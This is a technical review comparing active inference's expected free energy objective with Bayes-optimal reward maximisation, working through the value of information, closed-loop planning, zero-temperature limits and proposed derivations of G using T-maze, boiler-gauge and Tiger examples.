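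However, the choice between the cue and an arm is a real tie for an agent that values money in proportion to its amount. Better planning does not break the tie, and neither does a reward for information, because the cue and the arm both reveal where the money is. The agent's attitude to risk does. Kuhn gives the agent a utility equal to its total reward, in thousands of dollars, raised to the power c. With c = 0.5, the cue is worth 1 and the arm 0.71, so the agent reads the cue. With c = 2, the arm is worth 2, so the agent gambles.

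The formula for G implies that the active inference agent should also be indifferent between the cue and the arm, although Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues report that it chooses the cue because it is averse to risk. They give the gain and the loss equal and opposite log preferences, which average to zero, the same as for the cue. At both the cue and the arm, the agent expects to be equally uncertain about the context before it looks, and the ambiguity is zero. G is therefore the same for both.

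They acknowledge that the other agent would behave as they want if it were penalised $1 for staying in the middle and the loss were $1,001 instead of $1,000. (A closed-loop planner would need only the second change.) But they object that nobody can say whether the loss should count as 1,001 or 1,005, so they think it is better to leave the money as it is and build caution into the objective.

Kuhn answers that a curved utility function is standard in economics, not an improvised fix. This seems right. How much worse someone finds a loss than an equal gain is a fact about that person, and a modeller can estimate it from their other choices. Active inference has the same problem, because a modeller who turns dollars into log preferences must also decide how much each dollar counts.

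### What is information worth?

Decision theorists have a way to put a price on information without assuming that anyone wants it for its own sake. Wei traces it to Ronald Howard, who in 1966 asked how much reward a decision-maker would give up to have a clairvoyant resolve the uncertainty. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer extended the idea to imperfect information, such as a reading from an unreliable gauge. The value of an observation is the difference between two quantities:

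- without it, the agent picks one action and gets max E[R(s,a)], the highest expected reward that any single action offers;
- with it, the agent picks the best action for each observation o, and gets the average over o of max E[R(s,a) | o].

In the boiler example, the chance of overheating is 50%. Shutting the boiler down loses 4 units, leaving it on loses 10 if it is overheating, and leaving a safe boiler on loses nothing. Without a reading, the agent's best choice is to shut it down and lose 4. With the good gauge (right 90% of the time), the agent leaves the boiler on after a reading of "safe", with an expected loss of 1, and shuts it down otherwise. The average loss falls to 2.5, so the reading is worth 1.5 units. A reading from a perfect gauge would be worth 2 units.

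Now suppose that shutting the boiler down costs only 0.5. Leaving it on has an expected cost of 1 even after a reading of "safe", so the agent shuts it down whatever the gauge shows. The reading is therefore worth nothing, although it provides the same 0.368 nats of information as before.

The value of an observation can never be negative, because the agent is free to ignore it. A Bayes-optimal policy includes this value automatically. If b is the agent's present belief and b_o is its belief after observation o, a closed-loop planner values an action as

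Q(b,a) = R(b,a) + γ E[V(b_o)], with the expectation over o,

where V is the value of the best action available at a belief, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The open-loop planner replaces the last term with γV(E[b_o]), the value of the average belief. In the first T-maze, the belief after reading the cue is certain one way or the other, and each certainty is worth 1. The average of the two beliefs is 50-50, which is worth 0. The open-loop planner averages the beliefs before choosing an arm, and so loses the entire value of the cue.

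Friston and colleagues are therefore right that a value function on states cannot produce information-seeking, but Bayes-optimal planning uses a value function on beliefs. They also argue that the mapping from observations to expected free energy changes as the agent learns, and conclude that "one cannot learn to be curious". But a mapping from beliefs to actions can stay fixed, because the beliefs already contain what the agent has learned. Wei notes that meta-reinforcement learning, which trains agents on many related tasks, does produce agents that explore in a structured way.

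### How much of the gap does the bonus close?

Wei asks how well the bonus for information in expected free energy makes up for what open-loop planning overlooks. The analysis compares three agents, each written as a decision problem over beliefs:

| Agent | Reward at each step | How it predicts its next belief |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | Reward | Averages over what it might observe |
| Expected free energy | Reward plus information gain | Averages over what it might observe |
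| Bayes-optimal | Reward | Updates on each possible observation |

All three agents act in the same environment and update their beliefs as observations arrive. They differ only in how they plan. Wei scores them on reward alone, not on information gained, and measures how far the first two fall short of the Bayes-optimal agent. Wei calls this shortfall regret, although the benchmark agent has no access to the hidden state.

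The first step is to limit what an open-loop planner can lose by ignoring an observation. For a single decision, the value of an observation is at most

R_max × √(2 × information gain),

where R_max is the largest reward or penalty. In the T-maze with rewards of 1 and −1, this comes to 1.18, close to the cue's true value of 1. In the boiler example it is 8.58, while the reading is worth 1.5 in one case and nothing in the other. An observation that provides no information can have no value, but an informative one may or may not be valuable.

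Wei then adds up these losses over an endless sequence of steps. The result is an upper bound on each agent's shortfall:

open-loop shortfall ≤ ε/(1−γ) + (C+1)γR_max I/(1−γ)²

expected free energy shortfall ≤ ε/(1−γ) + (C+1)γR_max I/(1−γ)² − (C+1)I/(1−γ)

Here I is the Bayes-optimal agent's average information gain per step. C limits how often the other agents take a given action at a given belief, as a multiple of how often the Bayes-optimal agent does. ε measures how much less an agent values the Bayes-optimal agent's choices than its own. The two bounds are the same except that the bound for expected free energy subtracts a term for information.

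The theorem needs some strong assumptions:

- Preferences are strong enough that the reward an observation is expected to bring outweighs the resulting fall in how much there is left to learn.
- The expected free energy agent's ε is no larger than the open-loop agent's. Wei finds this reasonable because the bonus should make the agent behave more like the Bayes-optimal one, but that is part of what one would want the theorem to prove.
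- Every step provides at least 2 nats of information, whichever agent is acting.

Wei needs the last assumption for the algebra. Once information gain reaches 2 nats, it is at least as large as the square root in the earlier bound, so Wei can subtract the bonus directly from the loss. But the agent would have to gain that much information at every step forever, and seeing the roll of a die yields only 1.79 nats. The T-maze, the example that started the dispute, contains only 0.69 nats of uncertainty in total, so the theorem does not cover it.

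Wei describes the assumptions as conservative. In many problems the uncertainty disappears after a few steps and the three agents then behave almost alike, so a world that stays uncertain is the harder case. But the agents can still differ a great deal before then. In the T-maze the only cue is available at the first step, and the open-loop agent misses it and loses everything it could have gained.

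A lower upper bound also doesn't guarantee a smaller loss. With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and the most favourable values the assumptions allow for the other quantities (C = 1, I = 2 and ε = 0), the bounds are 360 for the open-loop agent and 320 for the expected free energy agent. But rewards between −1 and 1, discounted at this rate, must total between −10 and 10, so no agent can fall more than 20 short of another. Both bounds far exceed this maximum, so the difference between them doesn't show which agent does better.

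The bonus also removes a smaller share of the bound as the agent's horizon grows. If we ignore ε, that share is (1−γ)/(γR_max). When R_max is 1, this is 11% for γ = 0.9 and 1% for γ = 0.99.

Wei writes in the abstract that expected free energy "approximates the Bayes optimal RL policy via information value", but the analysis supports a weaker claim. Wei identifies what standard active inference leaves out of its planning and shows that the resulting loss can be large only where there is information to gain, so it makes sense to reward information gain. Wei does not show that an agent with this bonus comes close to Bayes-optimal behaviour, or even that it always earns more reward than an open-loop agent without the bonus.

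### Paying twice for the same information

The boiler shows how rough a substitute the bonus can be. Suppose that the agent can buy one reading from the good gauge before deciding whether to shut the boiler down, that it learns nothing else about the boiler, and that β is 1, so a nat of information counts as much as a unit of utility. This is the most that each kind of agent would pay:

| Agent | Shutdown costs 4 (reading is worth 1.5) | Shutdown costs 0.5 (reading is worth 0) |
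|---|---|---|
| Open-loop, reward only | 0 | 0 |
| Open-loop, with the bonus | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Closed-loop, reward only | 1.50 | 0 |
| Closed-loop, with the bonus | 1.87 | 0.37 |

The open-loop agent with the bonus undervalues the reading when it is useful and overvalues it when it is useless, because the value it assigns depends on how much the gauge reveals about the boiler and not on what is at stake. The closed-loop agent that maximises only reward values the reading exactly right.

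Adding the bonus to the closed-loop agent counts the information twice. The value the agent assigns to the reading already includes the benefit of the better decision that will follow, and the bonus also rewards the change in belief that leads to that decision. If a reading costs 1.7 units, this agent will buy it and lose 0.2 units on average.

Sophisticated inference, the closed-loop variant of active inference, is in this position. Wei points out that its planning would match Bayes-optimal planning without the information term, so one can no longer defend that term as compensation for open-loop planning. Depending on the environment and the strength of its preferences, the agent may collect information even when doing so reduces its reward. A larger β reduces the excess reward it gives up for information, which at β = 10 would be 0.037 units instead of 0.37.

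Double counting does little harm when the stakes are high. In the Tiger problem, a standard test, an agent must choose between two doors. The reward is 10 for opening the right door and −100 for opening the wrong one. The agent can listen first, which has a reward of −1 and gives a clue that is right 85% of the time. Opening a door at random has an expected reward of −45, and opening one after listening once has an expected reward of −6.5, not counting the −1 for listening. The first clue is therefore worth 38.5, and the information bonus adds only 0.27.

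Cooper and Velasquez tested closed-loop planners with and without the bonus in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*. These are some of the average rewards:

| Problem | Reward only | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 5.15 | 5.23 |
| Inspect four options, then pick one | 5.65 | 6.27 |
| Test and collect rocks on a grid with eight rocks | 11.75 | 19.57 |
| Inspect eight components for faults | −17.85 | −20.60 |

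The difference on Tiger is within the margin of error. The large gain with the rocks is not clear evidence against double counting, because these planners search only a few steps ahead. When a planner considers checking a distant rock, its search may end before it reaches the rock, which leaves out the reward that the check makes possible. The bonus then substitutes for reward beyond the horizon, much as it does for an open-loop planner.

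In the inspection problem, the bonus raised the share of components diagnosed correctly from 73% to 88% but lowered the reward, because the agent spent more on tests. Cooper and Velasquez regard this as a good trade-off between reward and accuracy. That may be true for an engineer who cares about accuracy beyond what the rewards specify, but then the rewards do not fully describe what the engineer wants.

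Cooper and Velasquez also argue that the bonus needs no tuning, because active inference measures both reward and information in nats, which fixes the weight on information at 1. But a reward of 10 or a penalty of 100 is not in nats until someone chooses β, and by using the raw numbers they in effect set β to 1. In their test on 100 randomly generated problems, a weight of 1 came close to earning the most reward in 9% of cases when the agent planned one step ahead and in 32% when it planned three.

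### Information with no later use

Limited planning makes the two objectives hard to tell apart, because a bonus for information can make up for reward that the planner fails to foresee. This problem doesn't arise at the last step, where no decision follows the observation, so open-loop and closed-loop planning are the same and the value of information is zero. A Bayes-optimal agent whose rewards depend only on the boiler would give up no reward to read the good gauge rather than the broken one, whereas the expected free energy agent would give up as much as 0.368 nats of pragmatic value.

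A defender of a separate information bonus could answer that an animal usually goes on living after its current plan ends, so what it learns today may be useful later in ways it cannot yet imagine. This is a good reason for an agent with a short planning horizon to collect information. But it justifies the bonus by the reward that the information will eventually bring, so it does not apply when the agent knows that the information will never be useful.

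Friston and colleagues describe minimising expected free energy as Bayes-optimal both for making decisions and for designing experiments. Wei also suggests that "Bayes-optimal" may have this wider meaning in active inference. The two standards conflict when an agent must pay for information it cannot use. If the final reading costs 0.2 units and β is 1, the expected free energy agent buys it, as a good experimenter would, although a good decision-maker would not.

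## When do the two objectives choose the same actions?

The expected free energy agent that gives up 0.2 units for a useless final reading at β = 1 would refuse at β = 10, because the 0.2 units would then count as 2 nats and the reading would still yield only 0.368 nats. Stronger preferences (a larger β) therefore bring the agent's choices closer to those of an expected utility maximiser. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa and colleagues prove how close the choices come as β grows without limit. They call this the zero-temperature limit, because 1/β acts as the temperature in the corresponding physics.

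### The limit of strong preferences

Take an agent that sees its state and compares fixed sequences of actions. Its preference distribution over paths is proportional to exp(βR), where R is the total reward along a path. Putting this into the formula for G gives

G = −β E[R] − (entropy of the predicted path) + a constant,

where the constant is the same for every sequence. The expected reward has β in front of it and the entropy does not. As β grows, any difference in expected reward eventually outweighs any difference in entropy, so the sequence with the lowest G must be one of those with the highest expected reward. If several sequences tie on reward, the agent takes the one with the most entropy.

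For example, suppose one plan earns 0.9 for certain and another earns 1 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin. The coin toss has 0.69 nats more entropy, but its expected reward is 0.4 lower. The agent tosses the coin when β is below 1.73 and takes the certain 0.9 when β is higher.

Da Costa and colleagues also describe the limit as choosing the plan that puts the most probability on the best states, but this is a different rule. The coin has a 50% chance of reaching the best outcome and the sure plan has none, yet the sure plan is chosen for large β, as the proof requires. Inserting the limiting preference distribution into G does not rank the plans, because that distribution gives zero probability to every outcome except the best, which makes G infinite for both. Instead, one has to compare the plans at each finite β and see which has the lower G as β grows.

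### Why the standard scheme fails at two steps

Da Costa and colleagues ask whether the agent's policy is Bellman optimal, meaning that no other policy offers more expected future reward from any state at any time. In their version of standard active inference, the agent gives each sequence of actions a weight of exp(−G), adds up the weights of all the sequences that begin with the same action, and takes the action with the largest total. They prove that the resulting policy is Bellman optimal in the limit if the agent plans one step ahead, because each sequence is then a single action and the result for sequences applies directly.

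The guarantee does not hold for two steps. Suppose an agent chooses between a risky and a safe first move. The risky move leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. The correct second action is "left" in X and "right" in Y. The correct action earns 1 and the wrong one earns nothing. The safe move earns 1 with probability 0.7, whatever the agent does next.

| First move | Expected reward, open-loop | Expected reward, closed-loop |
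|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0.5 | 1 |
| Safe | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Choice** | **Safe** | **Risky** |

The open-loop planner compares "risky, then left" and "risky, then right" with the safe move. Each risky sequence succeeds only half the time, so the planner chooses the safe move and gives up 0.3 on average. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* illustrates the same problem with an example of two routes to a goal, where the agent learns which one to take only after setting out.

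Stronger preferences make this agent's choice worse. When the preference strength β is below 0.41, the agent chooses a risky sequence over a safe one because its result is more uncertain, with an entropy of 0.693 nats compared with 0.611. Above 0.41, it chooses the safe sequence, however large β becomes.

Da Costa and colleagues attribute the failure to adding up the weights, which gives credit to later actions that the agent would never take. But as β goes to infinity, the largest weight dominates the sum and the agent starts on the best fixed sequence, so the failure in that limit comes from considering only fixed sequences. Adding up the weights causes a separate problem at finite β. Suppose that, in a deterministic world, action A allows ten continuations, one worth 1 and nine worth 0, while action B allows ten worth 0.8 each. The agent prefers B until β reaches about 11.5, because until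 then the weights of B's continuations add up to more than those of A's.

The two-step failure can occur only when the agent is uncertain about what will happen. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) attributes the weakness of fixed plans to their inability to react to the environment, and notes that they are optimal when the dynamics are deterministic and the agent knows the first state. In that case, the agent knows the result of every move and has nothing to react to. Standard active inference is then optimal in the limit on any horizon, so "not beyond one step" means only that optimality is not guaranteed for longer horizons.

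### Planning backwards

The remedy is sophisticated inference, which Friston, Da Costa and colleagues introduced in *Sophisticated Inference*. They took the name from economics, where "sophistication" means having beliefs about beliefs. A sophisticated agent asks "what would I believe about what would happen if I did that". In a problem with visible states, it scores an action by

G(action) = G of the next step + E[G of the best action in the state it reaches].

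The last term applies the same formula again, and so on until the final step. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the limit this is the same as backward induction, which finds the best last action for every state, then the best second-to-last action given those, and works back to the present.

The proof follows the same order. The earlier result covers the last decision, which is a one-step problem. If the agent will act optimally from the second step onwards, then the G of a first action is −β times the reward that follows from it, minus an entropy term. The reward term dominates as β grows, so the first action is also optimal.

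In the two-step problem, the sophisticated agent scores the risky move at −β − 0.693 and the safe move at −0.7β − 0.611, omitting the constant. The risky move has the lower score for every positive β, so the agent chooses the same move as the Bayes-optimal policy for all such β, not just in the limit.

The published algorithm differs from the idealised one in two ways that can reduce reward. One is that it averages over the agent's later actions, weighted by exp(−G), whereas the theorem uses only the best one. Suppose one move leads to a panel of ten buttons, one worth 1 and nine worth nothing, and another leads to a sure 0.6. At β = 1 the agent predicts that it will press the right button with probability 0.23, so it takes the 0.6. It prefers the panel only when β exceeds 2.6. Yet the agents in the published simulations always take their most probable action, so they would have pressed the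 right button if they had chosen the panel.

The algorithm also stops searching along any branch whose probability falls below 1/16. If a move has a 5% chance of leading to a junction where every exit loses 100, the search never reaches the loss.

Friston and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated rat in a T-maze. When they made the cue's location mildly unpleasant, with a penalty of 1 nat, a rat that planned two moves ahead still went there and then collected the reward. A rat that looked one move ahead stayed at the centre, because it would gain only 0.49 nats of information from the cue. The two rats differed both in how far they looked ahead and in whether they planned in a closed loop, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

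In another experiment, a rat was placed in a maze of 64 squares, some of which gave shocks, with a target near the centre. The rat knew where the shocks were and nothing else in the maze was uncertain, so every path had zero entropy and G ranked the paths exactly as expected utility would, at any β. The result depended only on how far ahead the rat planned. When it planned one or three moves ahead, it got stuck behind a barrier of shocks near the target, and when it planned four moves ahead, it took the shortest path.

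### Hidden states and other conditions

When the agent cannot observe the state, G has an extra term for ambiguity. This term isn't multiplied by β either, so the argument about large β still holds, provided the agent's beliefs are exactly those given by Bayes' rule. Backward induction then runs over beliefs instead of states.

Ties now go to the plan for which the entropy of predicted states minus ambiguity is highest. Da Costa and colleagues say that this makes the agent's observations maximally informative, but the boiler is a counterexample. Reading a gauge does not change the boiler, so the entropy of predicted states is the same whichever gauge the agent reads. If the reward is also the same, the tie goes to the gauge with the least ambiguity, which is the stuck one, and the agent learns nothing from it.

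The theorems rest on these conditions:

- There are finitely many states, actions and time steps.
- The agent knows how its actions change the state and, if the state is hidden, how states produce observations.
- It knows the reward of every state, and its preferences are proportional to exp(βR).
- Its inference is exact.
- It takes the best action and does not draw one at random.
- β grows without limit.

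An agent that has to learn its environment does not meet the second condition, and one with only an approximate posterior does not meet the fourth. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that when inference is inexact, the agent's reward depends on how accurate its approximation is.

Their conclusion that sophisticated inference "will vastly outperform" the standard scheme in most reward maximisation tasks goes beyond the theorems. These show that sophisticated inference is optimal in the limit and that the standard scheme need not be, but not how large the difference is or how often it arises. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, both schemes reached the reward in all 200 episodes on a deterministic T-maze.

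### How strong do preferences have to be?

No real agent has infinitely strong preferences, but in a finite problem it does not need them. Suppose that two plans differ in expected reward by Δ, and that the worse plan has an advantage of δ nats in information or entropy. G then favours the better plan as soon as

βΔ > δ, or β > δ/Δ.

Wei's version of the objective leads to the same condition. It divides every term by β, so the agent maximises expected reward plus 1/β times information gain.

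Suppose an agent takes one last reading of the boiler, will make no decision afterwards, and has no preference about what the gauge reads. The good gauge provides 0.368 nats of information. The broken one provides none, but someone pays the agent a little extra to read it. An expected utility maximiser reads the broken gauge, however small the payment. The table shows how large β must be before the expected free energy agent does the same.

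| Extra reward | β needed | Preference for a reward of 1 over a reward of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.68 | 40 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 36.8 | 10¹⁶ to 1 |

The last column gives the ratio of the two preference probabilities, exp(β). To act on a difference of 0.01 units, the agent has to give the larger reward 10¹⁶ times the preference probability of the smaller.

For any one finite problem, a large enough β ensures that minimising expected free energy also maximises expected reward. If the agent sees its state, the entropy of a path is at most the number of steps times the log of the number of states. For eight moves on 64 squares this is 33.3 nats, so a β of 333 guarantees the better plan whenever the plans' expected rewards differ by at least 0.1. No single β works for every problem, because the difference in expected reward can always be smaller.

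Published simulations are often far from the limit. In the T-maze of *Sophisticated Inference*, reward and punishment are only 4 nats apart. On its last move, an agent with these preferences would accept a chance of reward up to 17 percentage points lower, and an equally higher chance of punishment, to learn which arm was which.

The condition βΔ > δ also assumes that the agent always takes the plan with the lowest G. If it instead draws plans with probability proportional to exp(−G), it is equally likely to choose either plan when β reaches the threshold. With a payment of 0.1 for reading the broken gauge, β would have to be about 50 for the agent to choose that gauge 99% of the time. Multiplying G itself by a large number would not make the agent switch to the broken gauge, because an agent that favours the good gauge at β = 1 would only choose it more reliably.

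Some agents never match an expected utility maximiser exactly. In the convex MDP version of G, an agent choosing between two buttons always does better by sometimes pressing the worse one. If the better button is worth 1 and the worse one 0, the agent presses the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(β)), which is about 0.7% at β = 5 and stays above zero for any finite β.

### Newer closed-loop schemes

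A search tree soon becomes too large to compute. The rat in the 64-square maze had five actions, which gives 390,625 sequences of eight moves. *On Efficient Computation in Active Inference* (Paul, Sajid and colleagues, 2023) instead uses dynamic programming to compute G backwards from the final step, storing the value of each action in each state and reusing it. In a visible maze of that size, this takes 64 × 5 × 8 = 2,560 evaluations. If the states are hidden, the agent has to plan over its possible beliefs, and there can be far more beliefs than states.

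*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) further extends the recursion by adding a second agent, so that the tree alternates between one agent's moves and observations and the other's.

Two papers from 2026 do closed-loop planning with a probability distribution instead of a tree. The planner fits a joint distribution over future states and actions, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Extra factors in its model, called epistemic priors, reward information. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* and a paper by Nuijten and de Vries both test this approach on the Reactivity Maze, where an agent moves around a ring of five squares.

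One of two squares on a ring is the goal, and the agent does not know which. Finishing on the goal earns 1, finishing on any other square of the ring loses 1, and a safe retreat earns 0.33. These figures are for the highest setting of a parameter that controls how reliably the agent moves. A cue reveals the goal, but an agent that leaves the cue lands on a random square of the ring. A fixed sequence such as "cue, leave, move two squares" therefore reaches the goal one time in five, for an average of −0.6. An agent that chooses its last move after seeing where it has landed can earn 1 every time.

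These are the shares of episodes in which each planner reached the goal:

| Planner | 200-episode test | 100-episode test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard expected free energy | 61% | 12% |
| Sophisticated inference | 94% | 95% |
| Joint distribution with epistemic priors | 100% | 98% |
| Joint distribution without them | 17% | 44% |

Nuijten and de Vries, who ran the 100-episode test, conclude that success requires both a reward for information and closed-loop planning, but that the planning need not be a tree search. The two planners with both features, sophisticated inference and the joint distribution with epistemic priors, reached the goal in at least 94% of episodes in each test. The standard agent's score fell from 61% to 12% between two nearly identical mazes, so the size of its disadvantage evidently depends on details of the set-up.

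Nuijten and de Vries also tried a planner with epistemic priors whose distribution treated actions as independent of states. It visited the cue every time but reached the goal in only 1% of episodes. This planner is more limited than an ordinary open-loop one because it cannot represent which action leads where. A fixed plan would be enough once the agent has landed on the ring and knows the goal, so the lack of closed-loop planning does not by itself explain the low success rate.

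A Bayes-optimal reward maximiser would visit the cue without an information bonus, because doing so raises its expected reward from 0.33 to 1. The successful agents therefore did what reward maximisation recommends in this maze. The planners in the bottom row of the table could not represent the plan "visit the cue, then do what it indicates", so their results do not show that a reward maximiser needs an information bonus. In the 200-episode test, later actions could depend on the agent's location but not on what the cue had shown. In the other test, they could depend on the true goal whether or not the agent had visited the cue, so the planner had no reason to go there.

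The bonus matters even less when the agent gets information as a by-product of acting. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* also includes a grid world in which the agent has to find a key and unlock a door. The joint-distribution planner succeeded in 89% of episodes with or without epistemic priors, since it saw the key and the door as it moved around.

### Does active inference contain reward maximisation?

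Da Costa and colleagues write that the behaviour active inference can produce includes the optimal solution to the Bellman equation, the formula behind backward induction. Friston and colleagues similarly say that, in the zero-temperature limit, sophisticated inference "recovers" Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximises reward while planning for how its beliefs will change. On this reading, reward maximisation is the special case of active inference in which preferences are very strong.

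This holds mathematically for any function R of the state, not only reward, so a modeller can replace R with a curved utility function and get a risk-averse agent. The limit also removes some of the odd choices described earlier. For example, the paraglider who turned down a guaranteed flight from 1.2 kilometres for a gamble on a lower mountain would take the guaranteed flight once β exceeded 1.12.

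The only property of the entropy term that the proof uses is that it stays bounded as β grows, so any other bounded term, such as a bonus for turning left, would work just as well. The theorem therefore doesn't support the particular way active inference values information. Active inference differs from Bayes-optimal planning in that its agent will give up utility for information it has no later use for, and in the limit the agent stops doing this.

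A defender could reply that physical theories often have such limits. Relativity, for example, reduces to Newton's mechanics at low speeds, and this isn't considered a flaw. But physicists can measure an object's speed and use relativity to predict how far Newton's mechanics will be wrong, whereas in most simulations the modeller chooses β. The comparison would be fair if researchers could measure β for an animal in one task and use it to predict how much food the animal would give up for useless information in another. The limit would then be a substantive result about when reward maximisation is a good approximation.

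The limit result is also weaker for the standard scheme than its proponents need. In the two-step problem, the standard agent does not take the risky move at any β above 0.41, so only the sophisticated version includes closed-loop reward maximisation as a limiting case. Conversely, minimising expected free energy is exactly a special case of maximising expected utility at every β, but only if utilities can depend on beliefs.

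Treating planning as Bayesian inference does not require the limit either. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) puts a probability distribution over whole policies, which specify what to do in every state, and sets each policy's probability using its expected return. It adds no entropy term to the objective, so the ranking of policies by expected return does not change.

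## Does expected free energy follow from variational inference?

Planning as inference does not have to reward information, but proponents of active inference hold that their version must. Reinforcement learning researchers often add an exploration bonus simply because it helps. Friston and colleagues say that the reward for information in expected free energy, G, instead comes from the same principle that governs perception.

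Millidge and colleagues, in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, set out the usual argument for this:

1. Under the free energy principle, everything about an agent changes so as to minimise free energy, including whatever determines its choice of plan.
2. The agent has prior beliefs about which plans it will follow.
3. If it did not expect to follow plans that minimise free energy, it would choose other plans, and so would not be a free energy minimiser after all.
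4. It must therefore expect to follow the plans that will minimise free energy in the future. Since it has not yet made the future observations, it chooses plans by their expected free energy.

The last step assumes that G is the extension of variational free energy, F, to future observations. Millidge and colleagues argue that it is not.

### The free energy of the future

F has two properties that Millidge and colleagues think any extension to the future should keep. Minimising it brings the agent's belief closer to the exact posterior, and it is an upper bound on surprise. They propose the free energy of the future, or FEF, which has both. It differs from G in one term:

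FEF = E[ln Q(s|o) − ln P~(o,s)]

G = E[ln Q(s|plan) − ln P~(o,s)]

The FEF contains the belief the agent will hold after the observation, as F does, whereas G contains the belief it holds beforehand. Subtracting one line from the other gives

G = FEF − information gain.

The FEF is never lower than the expected surprise of future observations under the agent's preferences, −E[ln P~(o)]. If the agent's posterior is exact, G equals this expected surprise minus the information gain, so G is never higher than the expected surprise.

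The two gauges show how G differs from expected surprise. Each reads "safe" half the time, so the expected surprise is 0.916 nats for both. G is also 0.916 nats for the broken gauge, but 0.548 nats for the good one. Switching from the broken gauge to the good one therefore lowers G by 0.368 nats without changing the expected surprise.

Lowering G can even raise expected surprise. If someone adjusts the broken gauge to read "safe" 60% of the time, its expected surprise and its G both fall to 0.778. The agent still prefers the good gauge, which has a lower G but a higher expected surprise.

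This is a problem for the argument because, under the free energy principle, agents ultimately keep surprise low. F can stand in for surprise because surprise never exceeds it, so lowering F also limits surprise. Lowering a quantity that lies below surprise need not do so.

There is an exception when the agent's posterior is poor. In general,

G = expected surprise + posterior error − information gain,

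where the posterior error is the KL divergence from the agent's posterior to the exact one. Suppose the agent is so cautious that a reading from the good gauge moves its belief only to 70-30, when Bayes' rule requires 90-10. If we average over the agent's own beliefs, as Millidge and colleagues do, the posterior error is 0.154 nats and the information gain is 0.082. G is then 0.988, which is above the surprise. As the agent's inference improves, G falls, and it drops below the surprise once a reading moves the belief past about 73-27. G is therefore a proper upper bound only for an agent that is still bad at inference.

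A defender could say that the gap eventually closes, because an agent that has learned everything has no information left to gain. Millidge and colleagues accept this as a practical reason to explore, but point out that people justify any other exploration bonus the same way.

### Does the FEF discourage exploration?

Millidge and colleagues also claim that an agent minimising the FEF would explore as little as possible, because information gain appears in their breakdown of it as a cost. This depends on how one fills in the joint preference P~(o,s). For G they use the standard choice, P~(o)Q(s|o). With the same choice, the two posteriors in the FEF cancel:

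FEF = E[ln Q(s|o) − ln P~(o) − ln Q(s|o)] = −E[ln P~(o)].

The FEF then equals the negative of pragmatic value, so an agent that minimises it maximises expected utility, with the log preference as its utility. The agent is indifferent between the gauges, so it neither seeks nor avoids information.

The drawback appears when Millidge and colleagues factorise the joint preference differently, as a biased likelihood multiplied by the agent's predicted states, P~(o|s)Q(s|plan). Suppose the biased likelihood gives "safe" a probability of 0.8 whatever state the boiler is in. The table compares the two choices, along with a preference of 0.8 for a safe boiler combined with the true likelihood.

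| Joint preference | FEF, good gauge | FEF, broken gauge | G, good gauge | G, broken gauge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred readings, agent's posterior | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.548 | 0.916 |
| Biased likelihood, predicted states | 1.284 | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Preferred states, true likelihood | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.548 | 0.916 |

For the good gauge, the FEF exceeds G by 0.368 nats in every row. But the FEF penalises information only in the middle row, where G, rather than the FEF, equals expected surprise, so an agent minimising G would be indifferent between the gauges. Millidge and colleagues use one factorisation for the FEF and another for G, which makes the FEF appear to penalise information and G appear to reward it.

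An agent that minimises the FEF in its first form can also seek information when it is useful. If it plans in a closed loop, it maximises the expected total of its log preferences, so it is a Bayes-optimal reward maximiser. Such an agent will read a gauge whenever the reading is likely enough to improve a later decision. Millidge and colleagues similarly suspect that Bayes-optimal exploration requires a model that connects several time steps and includes learning, both of which their one-step analysis leaves out.

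### Trying to derive G directly

Millidge and colleagues also review attempts to derive G as a bound on expected surprise. One follows the standard derivation of F but replaces Q(s|o) with Q(s|plan). This gives an upper bound with the right expression inside the expectation. However, the expectation is taken as though states and observations were independent, whereas the one in G uses their joint distribution.

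The difference reverses the agent's choice. Averaged this way, the expression is 1.427 nats for the good gauge and 0.916 for the broken one, so the agent would read the broken gauge. To get from this bound to G, we have to assume either that observations are independent of states or that observing something leaves the agent's belief unchanged. Either assumption makes the information gain zero, but that is the term the derivation was meant to explain.

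Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, finds the same fault by another route. The usual derivation makes two approximations, which together imply that observations carry no information about states. Without them, the expected value of variational free energy is

risk over states + entropy of predicted observations.

This is the FEF with preferences over states and the true likelihood. The risk is 0.223 nats for every gauge, and the sum is 0.916 for both the good gauge and the broken one. The sum is only 0.279 for the stuck gauge, which shows "safe" 99% of the time, so its readings have an entropy of 0.056. An agent that minimised the sum would choose the stuck gauge, because the sum increases with the entropy of the readings whether or not they are informative.

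Kenny proposes dropping the entropy term and having the agent minimise a single KL divergence, from its predictions to its model of the world, for both perception and action. When the agent is predicting the future, this divergence is the risk over states. Kenny's reason is partly practical, since standard algorithms are guaranteed to reduce a KL divergence at every update, but not expected free energy. But Kenny assumes that this divergence is the right measure of a good prediction, so minimising it doesn't follow from inference any more than minimising expected free energy does.

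### A replacement for G

Millidge and colleagues propose a similar replacement. Their free energy of the expected future, or FEEF, is the KL divergence from what the agent predicts to what it wants, over states and observations together:

FEEF = E[ln Q(o,s|plan) − ln P~(o,s)].

The FEEF needs two models, an accurate one for making predictions and a biased one that encodes the agent's preferences. Its advantage is that it reduces to ordinary variational free energy once the observation is known, so an agent could use one objective for both perception and planning. G does not reduce to variational free energy in this way, because it still contains the belief from before the observation.

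They also say that agents minimising the FEEF will necessarily explore in the same way as agents minimising G, because both formulas subtract the same information gain. The gauges contradict this. With the standard choice of P~(o,s), the FEEF equals G minus ambiguity, which leaves only the risk:

| Nats | Good gauge | Broken gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Expected surprise | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Minus ambiguity | −0.325 | −0.693 |
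| Minus information gain | −0.368 | 0 |
| **FEEF** | **0.223** | **0.223** |

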